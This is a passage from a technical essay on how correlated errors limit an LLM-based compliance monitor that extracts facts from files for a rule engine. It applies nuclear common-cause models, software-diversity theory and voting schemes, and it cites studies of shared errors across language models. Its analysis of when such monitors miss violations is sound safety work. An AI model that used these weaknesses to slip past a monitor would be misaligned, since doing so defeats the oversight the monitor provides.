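Dependence also limits what a designer gains by adding conditions that the same violation would break. With independent errors, a third broken condition makes a miss 50 times less likely than two do. At β = 0.1, the third condition lowers the probability of a miss only from 0.23% to 0.20%, and adding more conditions cannot bring it below βQ. An extra condition protects much better if the monitor checks it in a different way, such as by looking up the recipient in the staff directory.

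When errors share a cause, finding one also makes others more likely. At β = 0.1, if the extractor has wrongly passed one broken condition, the chance that it has wrongly passed a second is 11.6% instead of 2%. When a component fails, users of Bäckström and colleagues' risk software for nuclear plants can treat similar components as unaffected, treat them as certain to fail, or calculate the conditional probability. If the similar components have since passed tests, staff can record this, and the software stops counting a shared failure. A reviewer who finds one wrong label in a file should likewise check the others, unless the cause clearly affects only one fact.

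### Causes that strike only some of the facts

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause affects every fact in the group. But a truncated thread may lack the approval and the request and still contain the recipient's address. Three other models allow for such partial failures, and analysts estimate the parameters of these models by counting how many components failed in each event.

Suppose the company tests its extractor on 10,000 files that all fail the same three release conditions, and counts how many of the three the extractor wrongly passes in each file.

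| Conditions wrongly passed | Files | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| One | 450 | 450 |
| Two | 45 | 90 |
| Three | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 515 | 600 |

The extractor got 600 of 30,000 labels wrong, so Q is 2%. Sixty of those 600 were in files where all three labels were wrong, so β is 60/600, or 0.1.

The multiple Greek letter model divides the wrong labels in steps. Of the 600 wrong labels, 150 (25%) occurred together with at least one other, and 60 of those 150 (40%) belonged to a triple. A larger group would need another ratio for each extra fact, and each ratio has its own Greek letter. Multiplying 25% by 40% gives the 10% that the beta-factor model uses, but the multiple Greek letter model also keeps the pairs. If the 45 pairs are evenly spread, the extractor wrongly passes any two particular conditions together in 0.35% of files, while the beta-factor model predicts 0.23%. The IAEA guide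 warns that neglecting these smaller combinations leads analysts to underestimate how often accidents occur. Counting the pairs as failures of the whole group would raise β to 0.25, but the beta-factor model would then predict a triple error in 0.5% of files instead of 0.2%.

The alpha-factor model counts events instead of failed components. If nₖ is the number of events in which exactly k of the m components fail, then

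αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

In the example, α₁ is 450/515, or 87.4%, α₂ is 8.7% and α₃ is 3.9%. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, give the formula that turns these factors back into probabilities. When every test covers all the components at once, the probability that a shared cause makes k particular components fail is

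Qₖ = [k / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (αₖ / αₜ) × Q, where αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ

Here C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the k − 1 other components that fail. For all three conditions, the formula gives 3 × (0.0388 / 1.165) × 2% = 0.2%, which matches the 20 files in 10,000.

Marshall, Rasmuson and Mosleh (1998), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimations*, prefer alpha factors to the multiple Greek letter model because they have a firmer basis in statistical sampling and allow defensible uncertainty ranges. Alpha factors can also be calculated from failure counts alone, without the number of times the components had to work, which plants often have to estimate. A company that tests its extractor on labelled files knows that number exactly, so it can read the 0.2% directly from its results. It needs alpha factors only if it measures Q on one set of files and coincidences on another.

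The binomial failure rate model describes how partial failures arise. Occasional shocks hit the group, and each component then fails independently with probability r. Some versions add lethal shocks, which disable every component. An output that the program cannot parse would be a lethal shock, and a truncated thread would be an ordinary one. A shock that makes some files harder to label than others is a simple case of varying difficulty.

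Analysts estimate r from how many components failed in the shocks they could see. In the example, if there are no lethal shocks, the expected ratio of triples to pairs is

r³ / [3r²(1 − r)] = r / [3(1 − r)]

Setting this equal to 20/45 gives r = 0.57. About 107 of the 10,000 files would then have contained a shared cause. The extractor would have got only one label wrong in 34 of them and none wrong in eight, so the test results would not have revealed the shared cause in those files.

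A European and a Scandinavian comparison both found that the choice of model matters little if analysts use consistent data, according to the IAEA guide. That reassurance does not extend to groups much larger than those in the data. Fitted to the same test of three facts, the models give the following results for three and for ten:

| Model | Three of three wrong | Ten of ten wrong | At least one of ten wrong |
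|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.0008% | practically 0% | 18.3% |
| Beta factor, β = 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.8% |
| Binomial failure rate, r = 0.57 | 0.2% | 0.004% | about 14% |

The two dependent models differ by a factor of 50 for ten simultaneous errors. A company that needs to know how ten facts fail together should therefore test all ten together instead of extrapolating from three.

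### Facts are not identical pumps

These models usually assume that the components in a group are interchangeable, so one Q applies to all of them. That is reasonable for identical pumps doing the same job, but the ten release conditions are different questions. If the extractor falsely reports an approval in 2% of cases and encryption in 0.2%, then with a β of 0.1, the probability of the shared cause is 0.2% when calculated from the first rate and 0.02% from the second. Shorthill and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency as a limit of their method.

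Bäckström and colleagues relax the assumption by giving each combination of failures its own probability instead of a share of Q. This works for three facts, which have four combinations of two or more, but ten facts have 1,013. A company would have to limit itself to combinations with a plausible cause, such as the facts from the email thread or those about the recipient's firm.

One fact may belong to several such groups. Shorthill and colleagues use a version of the beta-factor model that allows this by giving each group its own β. For example, the approval condition could share one β with the other facts in the email thread and another with the facts that depend on the meaning of "manager". The β values for any one fact can add up to at most 1, since they are shares of the same errors.

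Missed and spurious facts need separate groups because many causes produce only one kind of error. A truncated thread hides the request and the approval, which causes missed facts and false alarms. A prompt that favours "true" causes spurious facts and missed violations. But a single cause can produce both kinds of error. If an attachment fails to load and the system treats anything unstated as false, the extractor may miss the label that permits release and also wrongly report that the file contains no passwords.

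The direction of the errors matters most when a file breaks several conditions. A cause that scrambles all ten labels will usually make the extractor miss at least one true condition, so the monitor still holds the file, whereas one that pushes all ten towards true releases it. The airline system JevAct is vulnerable to the second problem because it counts most unclear answers as yes. A conversation that leaves the model unsure about everything would produce many yes answers at once.

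To measure both directions, the company must test the extractor on compliant files, where only misses can occur, and on files with several broken conditions, where spurious facts can coincide. It must also decide which coincidences have a shared cause. Marshall and colleagues count an event as common-cause only if two or more components fail or degrade, the failures are close enough in time to threaten the task, one cause and one coupling mechanism explain them, and the fault lies within the components. For extraction, the errors must occur on the same file rather than close together in time, and the last condition excludes wrong rules and parsing failures.

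Pumps fail so rarely that two failures at once usually suggest a shared cause, but extractors err often enough that some of their errors coincide by chance. In the test of 10,000 files, about seven of the 45 pairs would have arisen by chance, so attributing all 45 to shared causes would slightly overestimate the dependence.

### Where the numbers would come from

Marshall and colleagues compiled a database of failures at US nuclear plants between 1980 and 1995, using the plants' reports to the regulator and an industry-wide reliability system. Analysts pool data because a single plant has too few multiple failures to support an estimate. There is no generic database of this kind for extraction errors, and pooling would be harder because companies differ in their facts, documents and models.

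For a first screening, the IAEA guide suggests a β of 0.1, which it calls presumably conservative. That judgement rests on experience with plant equipment, and there is no reason to think 0.1 is conservative for one model reading one document.

A company can collect its own data faster than a power plant can. The imaginary test produced 65 files with two or more errors, while US plants recorded 13 common-cause events from 2017 to 2020, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The expense is in labelling the files correctly, and the results may become outdated as soon as the vendor changes the model.

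### Nuclear practice in 2026

Ma and colleagues reported at a safety assessment conference in Pittsburgh in July 2026 that nuclear risk assessments still rely mainly on the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models, which are more than 30 years old. Idaho National Laboratory updates the American estimates every five years from the latest 15 years of data. Common-cause events fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, which is good for the plants but makes the estimates harder to update.

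With so few events, analysts start with a prior, an estimate based on a broad class of equipment, and adjust it as data for the particular component come in. The laboratory used to use one prior for all equipment but now favours a separate one for each type. The alpha factors in the new prior for pumps are about 40–70% lower than in the general one, and those for strainers are two to three times as high. If a single average is misleading for pumps and strainers, a single β for all extracted facts probably is too.

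Analysts have also tried to estimate alpha factors separately for each cause. Plant operators had objected that the usual factors mix all causes, even when investigators already know why a component failed. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, for example, the alpha factor for two pumps failing together is 1.07% overall but 3.47% for environmental causes such as heat or debris. Separate values would also be useful for extractors, since a truncated document probably affects more facts than a misread date does.

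At the same conference, Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, argued that the data cannot support such a fine division. The database allows only one cause per event, although many failures have several, and it sometimes gives different causes for the same failure in different records. About a quarter of the estimates have an error factor (usually the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median) above 20, and the reviewers would treat any such parameter as undetermined. Ma and colleagues also prefer the estimates by component type for now and report no plans for further research on the causal ones. A company that divided its 65 coincidences among five causes would average only 13 per cause, and it would have the same difficulty deciding whether to blame a long thread or the length limit.

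Some shared causes are better left out of the parameters. Between 2006 and 2020, extreme environmental stress caused 21 common-cause events and about 64 independent failures at US plants. Its alpha factor for two components failing together is 0.219, roughly ten times the average for all causes. Wishart and colleagues argue that these failures follow directly from events such as debris blocking a plant's water intake, so analysts should model them as consequences of those events rather than as random failures. Barely legible scans may be the equivalent for an extractor. Averaging them into β would overstate the dependence for clean files and understate it for these scans, so a company that can recognise them should draw a separate fault tree for them.

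β is harder to estimate for software than for hardware, because there is far less failure data. Shorthill and colleagues chose the beta-factor model partly because it needs few parameters, and they set β by judgement. An analyst scores eight features of the system, including the diversity of the software, the similarity of its inputs and the quality of testing, then divides the sum of the scores by 100,000 to get β.

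They applied this method to eight identical processors that decide whether a reactor should shut down. For failures of all eight together, β was 0.429 for software and 0.045 for hardware. More than half of the software value comes from all eight running the same program, and about a quarter comes from shared inputs. The processors also work in pairs that read the same sensors, and each pair has an additional software β of 0.568. The two software values add up to 0.997, so the method treats almost every software failure as shared.

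Facts that one model extracts from one document would get the worst score for both diversity and inputs, and those two scores alone would make β about 0.48. This estimate is not usable for an extractor, because the weights are a judgement that Shorthill and colleagues made for copies of the same program doing the same job. An extractor, by contrast, can misread an approval and still recognise an encrypted message. Values of β derived from language models' answers would be better evidence.

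Nuclear practice also suggests that β may be the wrong tool for many of an extractor's shared errors. For digital control systems, Ma and colleagues distinguish internal common-cause failures, in which redundant copies of the software fail together, from external ones, in which a single digital failure disables several pieces of equipment that depend on it, possibly in different systems. They recommend modelling external failures explicitly in the system's logic instead of with the parameters used for hardware. One extractor that supplies ten facts to a rule engine resembles the external case, while several extractors answering the same question would resemble the internal one. Idaho National Laboratory is still studying whether operating records can provide failure rates and common-cause parameters for digital systems.

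## Cases that are hard for every extractor

Extraction errors can coincide even without a specific fault such as a truncated email thread, because some files are harder to read than others. An extractor may get every fact right in a two-line request with a typed form attached, but several wrong in forty pages of minutes in which people keep changing their minds. Software engineers worked out the mathematics of this in the 1980s, when they asked how often separately written programs would fail on the same input.

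### Independent on each case, dependent overall

The engineers were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without consulting one another and a computer compares the outputs. Its advocates assumed that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that failures can be dependent even if the teams never communicate. They gave each input x a difficulty θ(x), which is the probability that a program fails on x if we pick it at random from all the programs that teams might write. On any one input, two programs picked separately fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². If the input is also picked at random, the probability is the average of that square over all inputs:

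P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the mean difficulty and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty across inputs. Multiplying the two failure rates gives only the first term. This product is correct if all inputs are equally hard, and too low otherwise.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, under another with probability 0.6, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 that independence would give. A tail on the first coin makes the second condition more likely, even though neither coin affects the other.

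For the monitor, the input is a file, and the extractor's answers about different facts take the place of the programs. Suppose the extractor mislabels 2% of facts on average, but there are two kinds of file. In 95% of files it mislabels each fact with probability 0.5%, and in the other 5% with probability 30.5%. Within each kind of file, errors on different facts are independent.

| Outcome | Every file at 2% | 95% of files at 0.5%, 5% at 30.5% |
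|---|---|---|
| Two particular facts both wrong | 0.04% | 0.47% |
| Three particular facts all wrong | 0.0008% | 0.14% |
| At least one of ten facts wrong | 18.3% | 9.5% |

If a file fails three release conditions, the extractor is now nearly 180 times as likely to wrongly pass all three. False alarms on compliant files fall by about half, and half of the remaining false alarms come from the 5% of files that are hard. Dependence has the same two effects here as in the beta-factor model, although no single event makes the labels wrong together.

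In the beta-factor model, further broken conditions soon stop reducing the chance of a miss, but in the other model, each one still cuts that chance to about a third of its previous value for a hard file in this example.

Finding one wrong label in a file raises the probability that the file is hard from 5% to 76%, and the probability that another given label in it is wrong from 2% to 23%. If the company could recognise the hard files in advance and keep separate error rates for them, the formulas for independent errors would be exact within each group.

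### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known test of the assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities separately wrote programs for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. Much like a rule engine, each program read simulated radar data, determined which of fifteen conditions held, and combined the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

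Every program first had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all of them on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on 0.97% of the inputs. The table compares how often more than one program failed on the same input with how often this would happen if the programs failed independently at their individual rates.

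| Programs failing on the same test | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | about 127 | 1,255 |
| Three or more | about 0.5 | 704 |
| Eight | practically 0 | 2 |

When more programs must fail together, joint failures exceed the number expected under independence by a larger factor, as in the example with three release conditions. A second program still helped a great deal. The average program failed on about 700 of the million tests, and the average pair failed together on 13. If failures were independent, the average pair would have failed together on fewer than one.

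Similar training at one university can't explain the result, because programs from both universities had the common faults. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle they form, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. One of their programs failed 231 times because of this, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. But programs with the same mistake don't always fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds, but this caused two or more programs to fail together on only eight tests.

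Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one problem, and the programs were at most about a thousand lines long. The experiment also can't separate hard inputs from programmers' common habits of thought, but this doesn't affect difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, which is how often programmers fail on an input, whatever the reason. For decades, the cost of writing each program several times limited N-version programming to critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models write code cheaply.

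### Extractors with different weaknesses

The formula above assumes that all programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or test procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the probability that a program from method A and one from method B both fail is

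P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so diverse designs could in theory fail together less often than independent ones.

Suppose the company runs two extractors, one on the text of each file and one on images of its pages. Each has the error rates from the earlier example, with 5% of files hard for it. If the same files are hard for both, both extractors get a given fact wrong in 0.47% of files. If the two sets of hard files are unrelated, the figure is 0.04%, the same as for independent errors. If long threads are hard for the first extractor and blurred scans are hard for the second, and no file contains both, the figure is 0.02%.

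Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer some evidence that differences of this kind matter for language models. They estimated how differently two models produce text by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts together, since texts with shared patterns compress better. They also compared the wrong answers of 38 models on ten other benchmarks. Pairs that differed more in their writing shared fewer wrong answers, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after allowing for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning, and the correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared errors fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. The effect is modest, and even the most different models shared more errors than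 chance would produce.

### Language models fail on the same questions

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured errors that are independent on each question but strongly dependent overall. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Once they subtracted a model's average error on a question within each run, the remaining errors in its repeated answers were practically uncorrelated. But this average error accounted for a median of 90.6% of the variance, so averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74–79% if the answers had scattered evenly around the truth on each question.

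The proportions come from small models estimating numbers, so they may not apply to yes-or-no facts. They do suggest that running the same extractor on the same question again mostly reproduces its first error.

Different models often make the same mistakes, so using several catches fewer errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models in the first set were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In the second set, the figures were 42% and 12.7%. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As extractors become more accurate, they might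 therefore share a larger proportion of their remaining errors.

Part of this agreement may arise because some wrong options are more plausible than others. The measure also doesn't transfer directly to a monitor, because a fact has only two possible labels and two extractors that are both wrong about it always agree. The relevant quantity for the verdict is how often both are wrong.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), covers a task closer to extraction. A rubric judge is a model that marks a piece of work against a list of criteria. The researchers compared ordinary language models with Jev and Decider, two "decision models" that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The two kinds of model made many of the same errors, although the researchers had expected such different designs to fail on different items. On the 84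 rating-scale verdicts where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the verdicts from three language models matched Jev's answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Some of these apparent errors may not be errors, since 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes on material that several people had rated were on items where the raters disagreed. The criteria most like a monitor's facts were yes-or-no checks on a medical chatbot's replies. On those, the language models repeated 44.4% of Decider's confident errors, against 24.8% expected, and contradicted the rest. A second model would catch some confident errors in a monitor's labels, but fewer than you would expect from its own accuracy.

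### Why pairs of models are not enough

A designer with several extractors needs to know how often all of them are wrong about the same fact. This all-wrong rate limits the accuracy of any method that chooses among their answers, including voting. Researchers usually report the correlation between the errors of each pair of models instead.

Pairwise figures don't determine the all-wrong rate. Suppose that three extractors each mislabel a fact in 20 of 1,000 files, and that any two of them are wrong together in 4. Both columns of this table fit that description:

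| Number of files in which | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 |
|---|---|---|
| exactly one extractor is wrong | 36 | 48 |
| exactly two are wrong | 12 | 0 |
| all three are wrong | 0 | 4 |

Every extractor has the same error rate in both columns and every pair has the same correlation, yet the all-wrong rate is zero in one and 0.4% in the other. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general statement for three or more models and describes it as a classical fact of probability theory. (The paper writes the all-wrong rate as β, which has nothing to do with the beta factor.)

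To predict the all-wrong rate from pairs, an analyst must therefore assume something about how errors combine. A common choice is the Gaussian copula, which Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, apply to language models. In its simplest form, model j has a hidden score on each question,

Z_j = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ_j

and answers wrongly if the score falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets to match the model's own error rate. U is the same for all models on a question, ξ_j is separate for each model, both follow a standard bell curve, and ρ is the correlation between two models' scores. Once U is fixed, the models err independently. The copula is thus a difficulty model in which low values of U are hard questions. Turkmen and colleagues prove that, under this model, adding more models can't reduce the error of even the best combination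 below a certain floor. With models that are 98% accurate and ρ = 0.5, the floor is about 0.2%.

Chen tested such predictions on 67 models from 21 providers, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 competition problems from the MATH-500 benchmark (5.2%). A copula with one average correlation predicted a rate of 2.1%, and one fitted to each pair's correlation predicted 2.3%. A different copula, which makes joint failures more likely, predicted only 2.6%.

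Chen attributes the gap to questions that defeat every model. If a share s of questions does so, and each of m models otherwise errs independently with probability q, then

all-wrong rate = s + (1 − s) × q^m

This all-wrong rate never falls below s, however many models are used. In a Gaussian copula, every model has some chance of being right on every question, so the predicted all-wrong rate falls towards zero as models are added. The measurements fit the explanation that some questions are hard for every model. In random subsets of the 67 models, the observed rate matched the one-correlation copula's prediction for pairs, but the gap grew with more models, and the observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction for the full set.

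With only 17 events, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the all-wrong rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, and the 90% interval for the ratio of 2.5 is 1.7 to 3.4. A program marked the answers, so a question with a faulty reference answer would count as a failure of all 67 models, and even a few such questions would affect the results. On a harder set of mathematics problems, all the models were wrong on 13 of 298, and on a set of programming problems, 18 models were all wrong on 5 of 63. The predictions were too low on these sets as well.

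An analyst can also exaggerate the gap by accident, by using the wrong correlation in the copula formula. The correct one is the correlation between the hidden scores, which is 0.78 on MATH-500. The correlation between the right-or-wrong records is only 0.53, and using it gives a prediction of 0.16%, which makes the observed rate look 32 times too high. An earlier version of Chen's analysis contained this mistake.

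The format of a question strongly affects how often every model gets it wrong. When 79 graduate-level science questions were multiple-choice, there was no question that every model got wrong. When the same questions required a free answer, every model was wrong on ten of them. In a large pool, some weak model will usually guess the right option. Yes-or-no facts are even easier to guess, so a large pool of extractors should rarely be unanimously wrong about one. This doesn't help a company with three good extractors, which would not be guessing when the same ambiguous phrase misleads them. With so few extractors, though, pairwise correlations should predict fairly well how often all of them are wrong, judging from the small subsets in Chen's data.

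### One model on many facts

Most of these studies put one question to many models, and Fortuna and Bertalanič also put one question to the same model many times. The company's monitor instead has a single model answer ten questions about one file. None of the studies measures how often such a model gets several facts about the same case wrong at once. Rao and Callison-Burch had each judge mark several criteria for the same piece of work, but they compared the judges, not one judge's errors across criteria. They also did not test whether the questions in one request to a decision model affect one another's answers. The closest result so far is Huang and colleagues' test of ten questions about each clinical trial, which measured only whether a model's answers were consistent.

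The algebra is easier to apply to extraction than the numbers are. Littlewood and Miller found that inputs and programs can exchange roles in the mathematics, and their formula for diverse methods suits the release checklist. Each condition has its own difficulty function over files, and the covariance between two such functions measures how far errors on the two conditions coincide. For example, minutes full of reversals make both the approval and the request harder to extract, but not the recipient's address.

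It is hard to guess whether one model's errors on ten conditions are more or less dependent than different models' errors on the same condition. The ten conditions concern different matters and often different passages, so errors should coincide less than when several models read the same passage for the same fact. But all ten answers come from the same model and prompt, and sometimes from one reading of the file, which could make errors coincide more.

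The company could find out from its own files. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that engineers can hardly ever estimate difficulty for a new system, because they would need many separately written programs. An extractor, by contrast, gives ten answers on every file. The company can take 1,000 compliant files, have people check the labels, and count the misses in each file. With a miss rate of 2%, the two cases from the start of the section would look like this:

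| Misses among ten conditions | Files, if all are equally hard | Files, if 5% are hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 817 | 905 |
| One | 167 | 51 |
| Two | 15 | 12 |
| Three or more | 1 | 32 |

Both columns contain about 200 misses, so the average error rate doesn't distinguish them, but the last row does. Even 200 files would contain about six with three or more misses in the second case, and probably none in the first. Differences in difficulty between conditions can't explain this pattern, because if errors are independent, those differences make the number of misses per file vary slightly less than in the first column. A surplus of files with many misses is therefore evidence that errors are dependent.

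The same count for spurious facts is harder to collect because it requires files that break several conditions. A company has far fewer of these and may have to construct them. Constructed files may be easier to read than real ones, and the test would then underestimate how often the extractor passes several broken conditions at once.

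## Reliability block diagrams and redundant extractors

If one extractor makes too many errors, the company can run a second or a third and combine their answers. The benefit depends on how it combines them and how often the extractors are wrong about the same fact. Engineers use reliability block diagrams to compare such arrangements. Each block stands for a part that may work or fail, and the system works if a path of working blocks runs from one end of the diagram to the other.

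Blocks in series lie on a single path, so all of them must work. Parallel blocks lie on separate paths, so one is enough. A k-of-n group works if at least k of its n blocks do, which makes a series n-of-n and a parallel group 1-of-n. If each block works with probability R and the blocks fail independently, the probabilities are:

| Arrangement | Probability that it works | Three blocks at R = 98% |
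|---|---|---|
| Series | R^n | 94.1% |
| 2-of-3 | 3R² − 2R³ | 99.88% |
| Parallel | 1 − (1 − R)^n | 99.9992% |

### One diagram for each kind of success

A monitor should stop violations and let compliant actions through, and each task needs its own diagram. Suppose a file lacks a manager's approval and the recipient's firm has signed no confidentiality agreement. The monitor stops the file if the extractor labels either condition false, so the two labels are parallel:

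```
         ┌── approval labelled false ───┐
file ────┤                              ├──── rule engine ──── stopped
         └── agreement labelled false ──┘
```

A compliant file goes out only if the extractor labels all ten conditions true:

```
file ── condition 1 true ── condition 2 true ── … ── condition 10 true ── rule engine ── released
```

The rule engine is in series in both diagrams, so extra extractors can't make up for a wrong rule. Suppose the extractor mislabels 2% of facts and a mistake in the rules affects one file in a thousand. The monitor then catches 99.96% × 99.9% = 99.86% of files with these two faults, and the rules cause about 70% of the misses. It releases 81.6% of compliant files, and there the mistake in the rules hardly matters. (The diagram for stopping files leaves out those that the monitor holds for the wrong reason.)

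A violation rule reverses this arrangement. Catching a violation of the consent rule requires extracting all three elements correctly, so they are in series. A harmless file is cleared if any one of the elements it lacks is correctly found absent, so those elements are in parallel.

Process engineers draw the same pair of diagrams for emergency shutdown equipment. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives the example of two valves on one pipeline. Either valve can stop the flow, so the valves are parallel for shutdown. But either can close by mistake and halt production, so they are in series for keeping the plant running. In general, a system that acts when k of n devices call for action is an (n − k + 1)-of-n system for avoiding false trips. It tolerates n − k devices that fail to respond and k − 1 that respond without cause.

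Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) gives an example in which adding a second device that can trip the system by itself cuts the probability of failure from 3.3% to 0.14% but doubles the rate of false trips. Lundteigen and Rausand say false trips can lead to lost production, equipment wear, accidents during restart, and staff losing confidence in the system. False alarms from a file monitor can also make staff lose confidence in it.

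### A second extractor or a second monitor

To catch more violations of the consent rule, the company could run two complete monitors and raise an alarm if either one does. Or it could run two extractors and one engine, and count an element as present if either extractor finds it. Both designs need the same number of extractions. With independent errors at 2%, they compare as follows:

| Case | One monitor | Two monitors | Two extractors, one engine |
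|---|---|---|---|
| Violation missed | 5.9% | 0.35% | 0.12% |
| False alarm, customer brochure (two elements present) | 1.9% | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| False alarm, canteen menu (one element present) | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.16% |

Suppose one extractor misses the personal data and the other misses the outside recipient. If each extractor feeds its own monitor, neither raises an alarm, but the pooled labels still contain all three elements and trigger one. Pooling also lets spurious labels from different extractors combine, which explains the extra false alarms.

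For decades, reliability engineers have called the advantage of duplicating parts rather than whole systems the BP principle, after Barlow and Proschan. *On Component Redundancy Versus System Redundancy for a k-out-of-n System* (2017) proves a version for every k-of-n system, with a tie between the two approaches if one working part is enough. They also tie for the release checklist if a condition counts as met only when both extractors label it true, because the file then goes out in exactly the cases in which two separate monitors would both approve it. The company may still prefer to pool the labels so that a reviewer can see which condition is in dispute.

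Most proofs of the principle assume that parts fail independently. *Active Redundancy Allocation Strategy at Component and System Level* (Modok, Chowdhury and Kundu, 2026) notes that the principle needs extra conditions when parts are dependent. If an ambiguous phrase misleads both extractors, both designs fail. A second monitor protects against a crash of the first engine, but if it runs the same rules, it doesn't protect against mistakes in them.

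### Unanimity, majority and any-vote

Now suppose three extractors label every release condition, and the company chooses how many must label a condition true before it counts as met. In the left pair of columns, the three extractors' errors on the same fact are independent. In the right pair, those errors have a beta factor (β) of 0.5. Errors on different facts are independent in both pairs.

| Votes needed | Compliant file held | One broken condition, file released | Compliant file held, β = 0.5 | One broken condition, file released, β = 0.5 |
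|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single extractor | 18.3% | 1.7% | 18.3% | 1.7% |
| All three | 45.5% | 0.0005% | 33.1% | 0.7% |
| Two of three | 1.2% | 0.12% | 9.8% | 0.9% |
| Any one | 0.008% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |

Unanimity reduces missed violations but increases false alarms, and any-vote does the opposite. A majority vote of three extractors reduces both, because it is a 2-of-3 group in both diagrams. It cuts each kind of wrong verdict to about a fifteenth if errors are independent, but only to about half if β is 0.5.

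Shared errors also change which voting rule is best. With independent errors, switching from majority to unanimity makes missed violations about 250 times rarer. At β = 0.5, the switch lowers the miss rate only from 0.9% to 0.7%, and it raises the share of compliant files that the monitor holds from a tenth to a third.

### What escalation costs

The company could instead run two extractors, accept their labels when they agree, and send the file to a person when they don't. With independent errors at 2%, the extractors disagree about at least one of the ten conditions on 33% of compliant files, so people would have to read 330 of every 1,000 such files a day. At β = 0.5, they would read only 180, but the extractors would also agree on a wrong "true" for 1% of broken conditions instead of 0.04%. Shared errors reduce the reading because they cause no disagreement, so fewer of the files that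 need a person reach one.

Reviewers can skip disagreements between extractors that can't affect the verdict. If both extractors find passwords in a file, for example, the verdict is the same whether or not the message is encrypted. But every condition matters for a compliant file, and compliant files account for most of the reviewing, so this saves little work.

In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) tested paired extraction on 48 fields from each of eight knee surgery studies. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were both fully correct in 315 of the 384 fields. GPT-5.2 gave a plainly incorrect answer in 25 fields and Gemini in 21. Both were incorrect in 15 of the same fields, when only one or two such overlaps would be expected if their errors were independent. In 27 other fields, the models gave the same incomplete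 answer, so a system that escalated only disagreements would have accepted it without review. The abstract reports 365 fields in which at least one model was fully correct, but the detailed counts add up to 339. The sample is small, and a single unblinded reviewer graded the answers.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services uses unanimity in Automated Reasoning checks, a system that tests whether a chatbot's answer follows from a written policy. Bayless and colleagues described it in November 2025. A language model first turns the policy into variables and logical rules. Language models then use those variables to translate each question and answer into a premise and a conclusion. The system approves the answer only if the solver Z3 proves that the premise and the rules guarantee the conclusion. Approving a wrong answer is a missed violation, and rejecting a right one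 is a false alarm.

In one example, an older visitor with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter a park in the low season, and the chatbot answers no. The solver found that it is enough if the visitor buys $15 of park credit for $9, which reduces the senior discount but brings the total down to $35.34. When asked to judge the chatbot's answer directly, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted it.

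A mistranslation could still lead the solver to approve a wrong answer, so three language models translate the text separately. For each translated claim, the solver counts how many of the three translations logically imply it. By default, all three must imply it. Otherwise, the system reports the text as ambiguous and withholds approval. The check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

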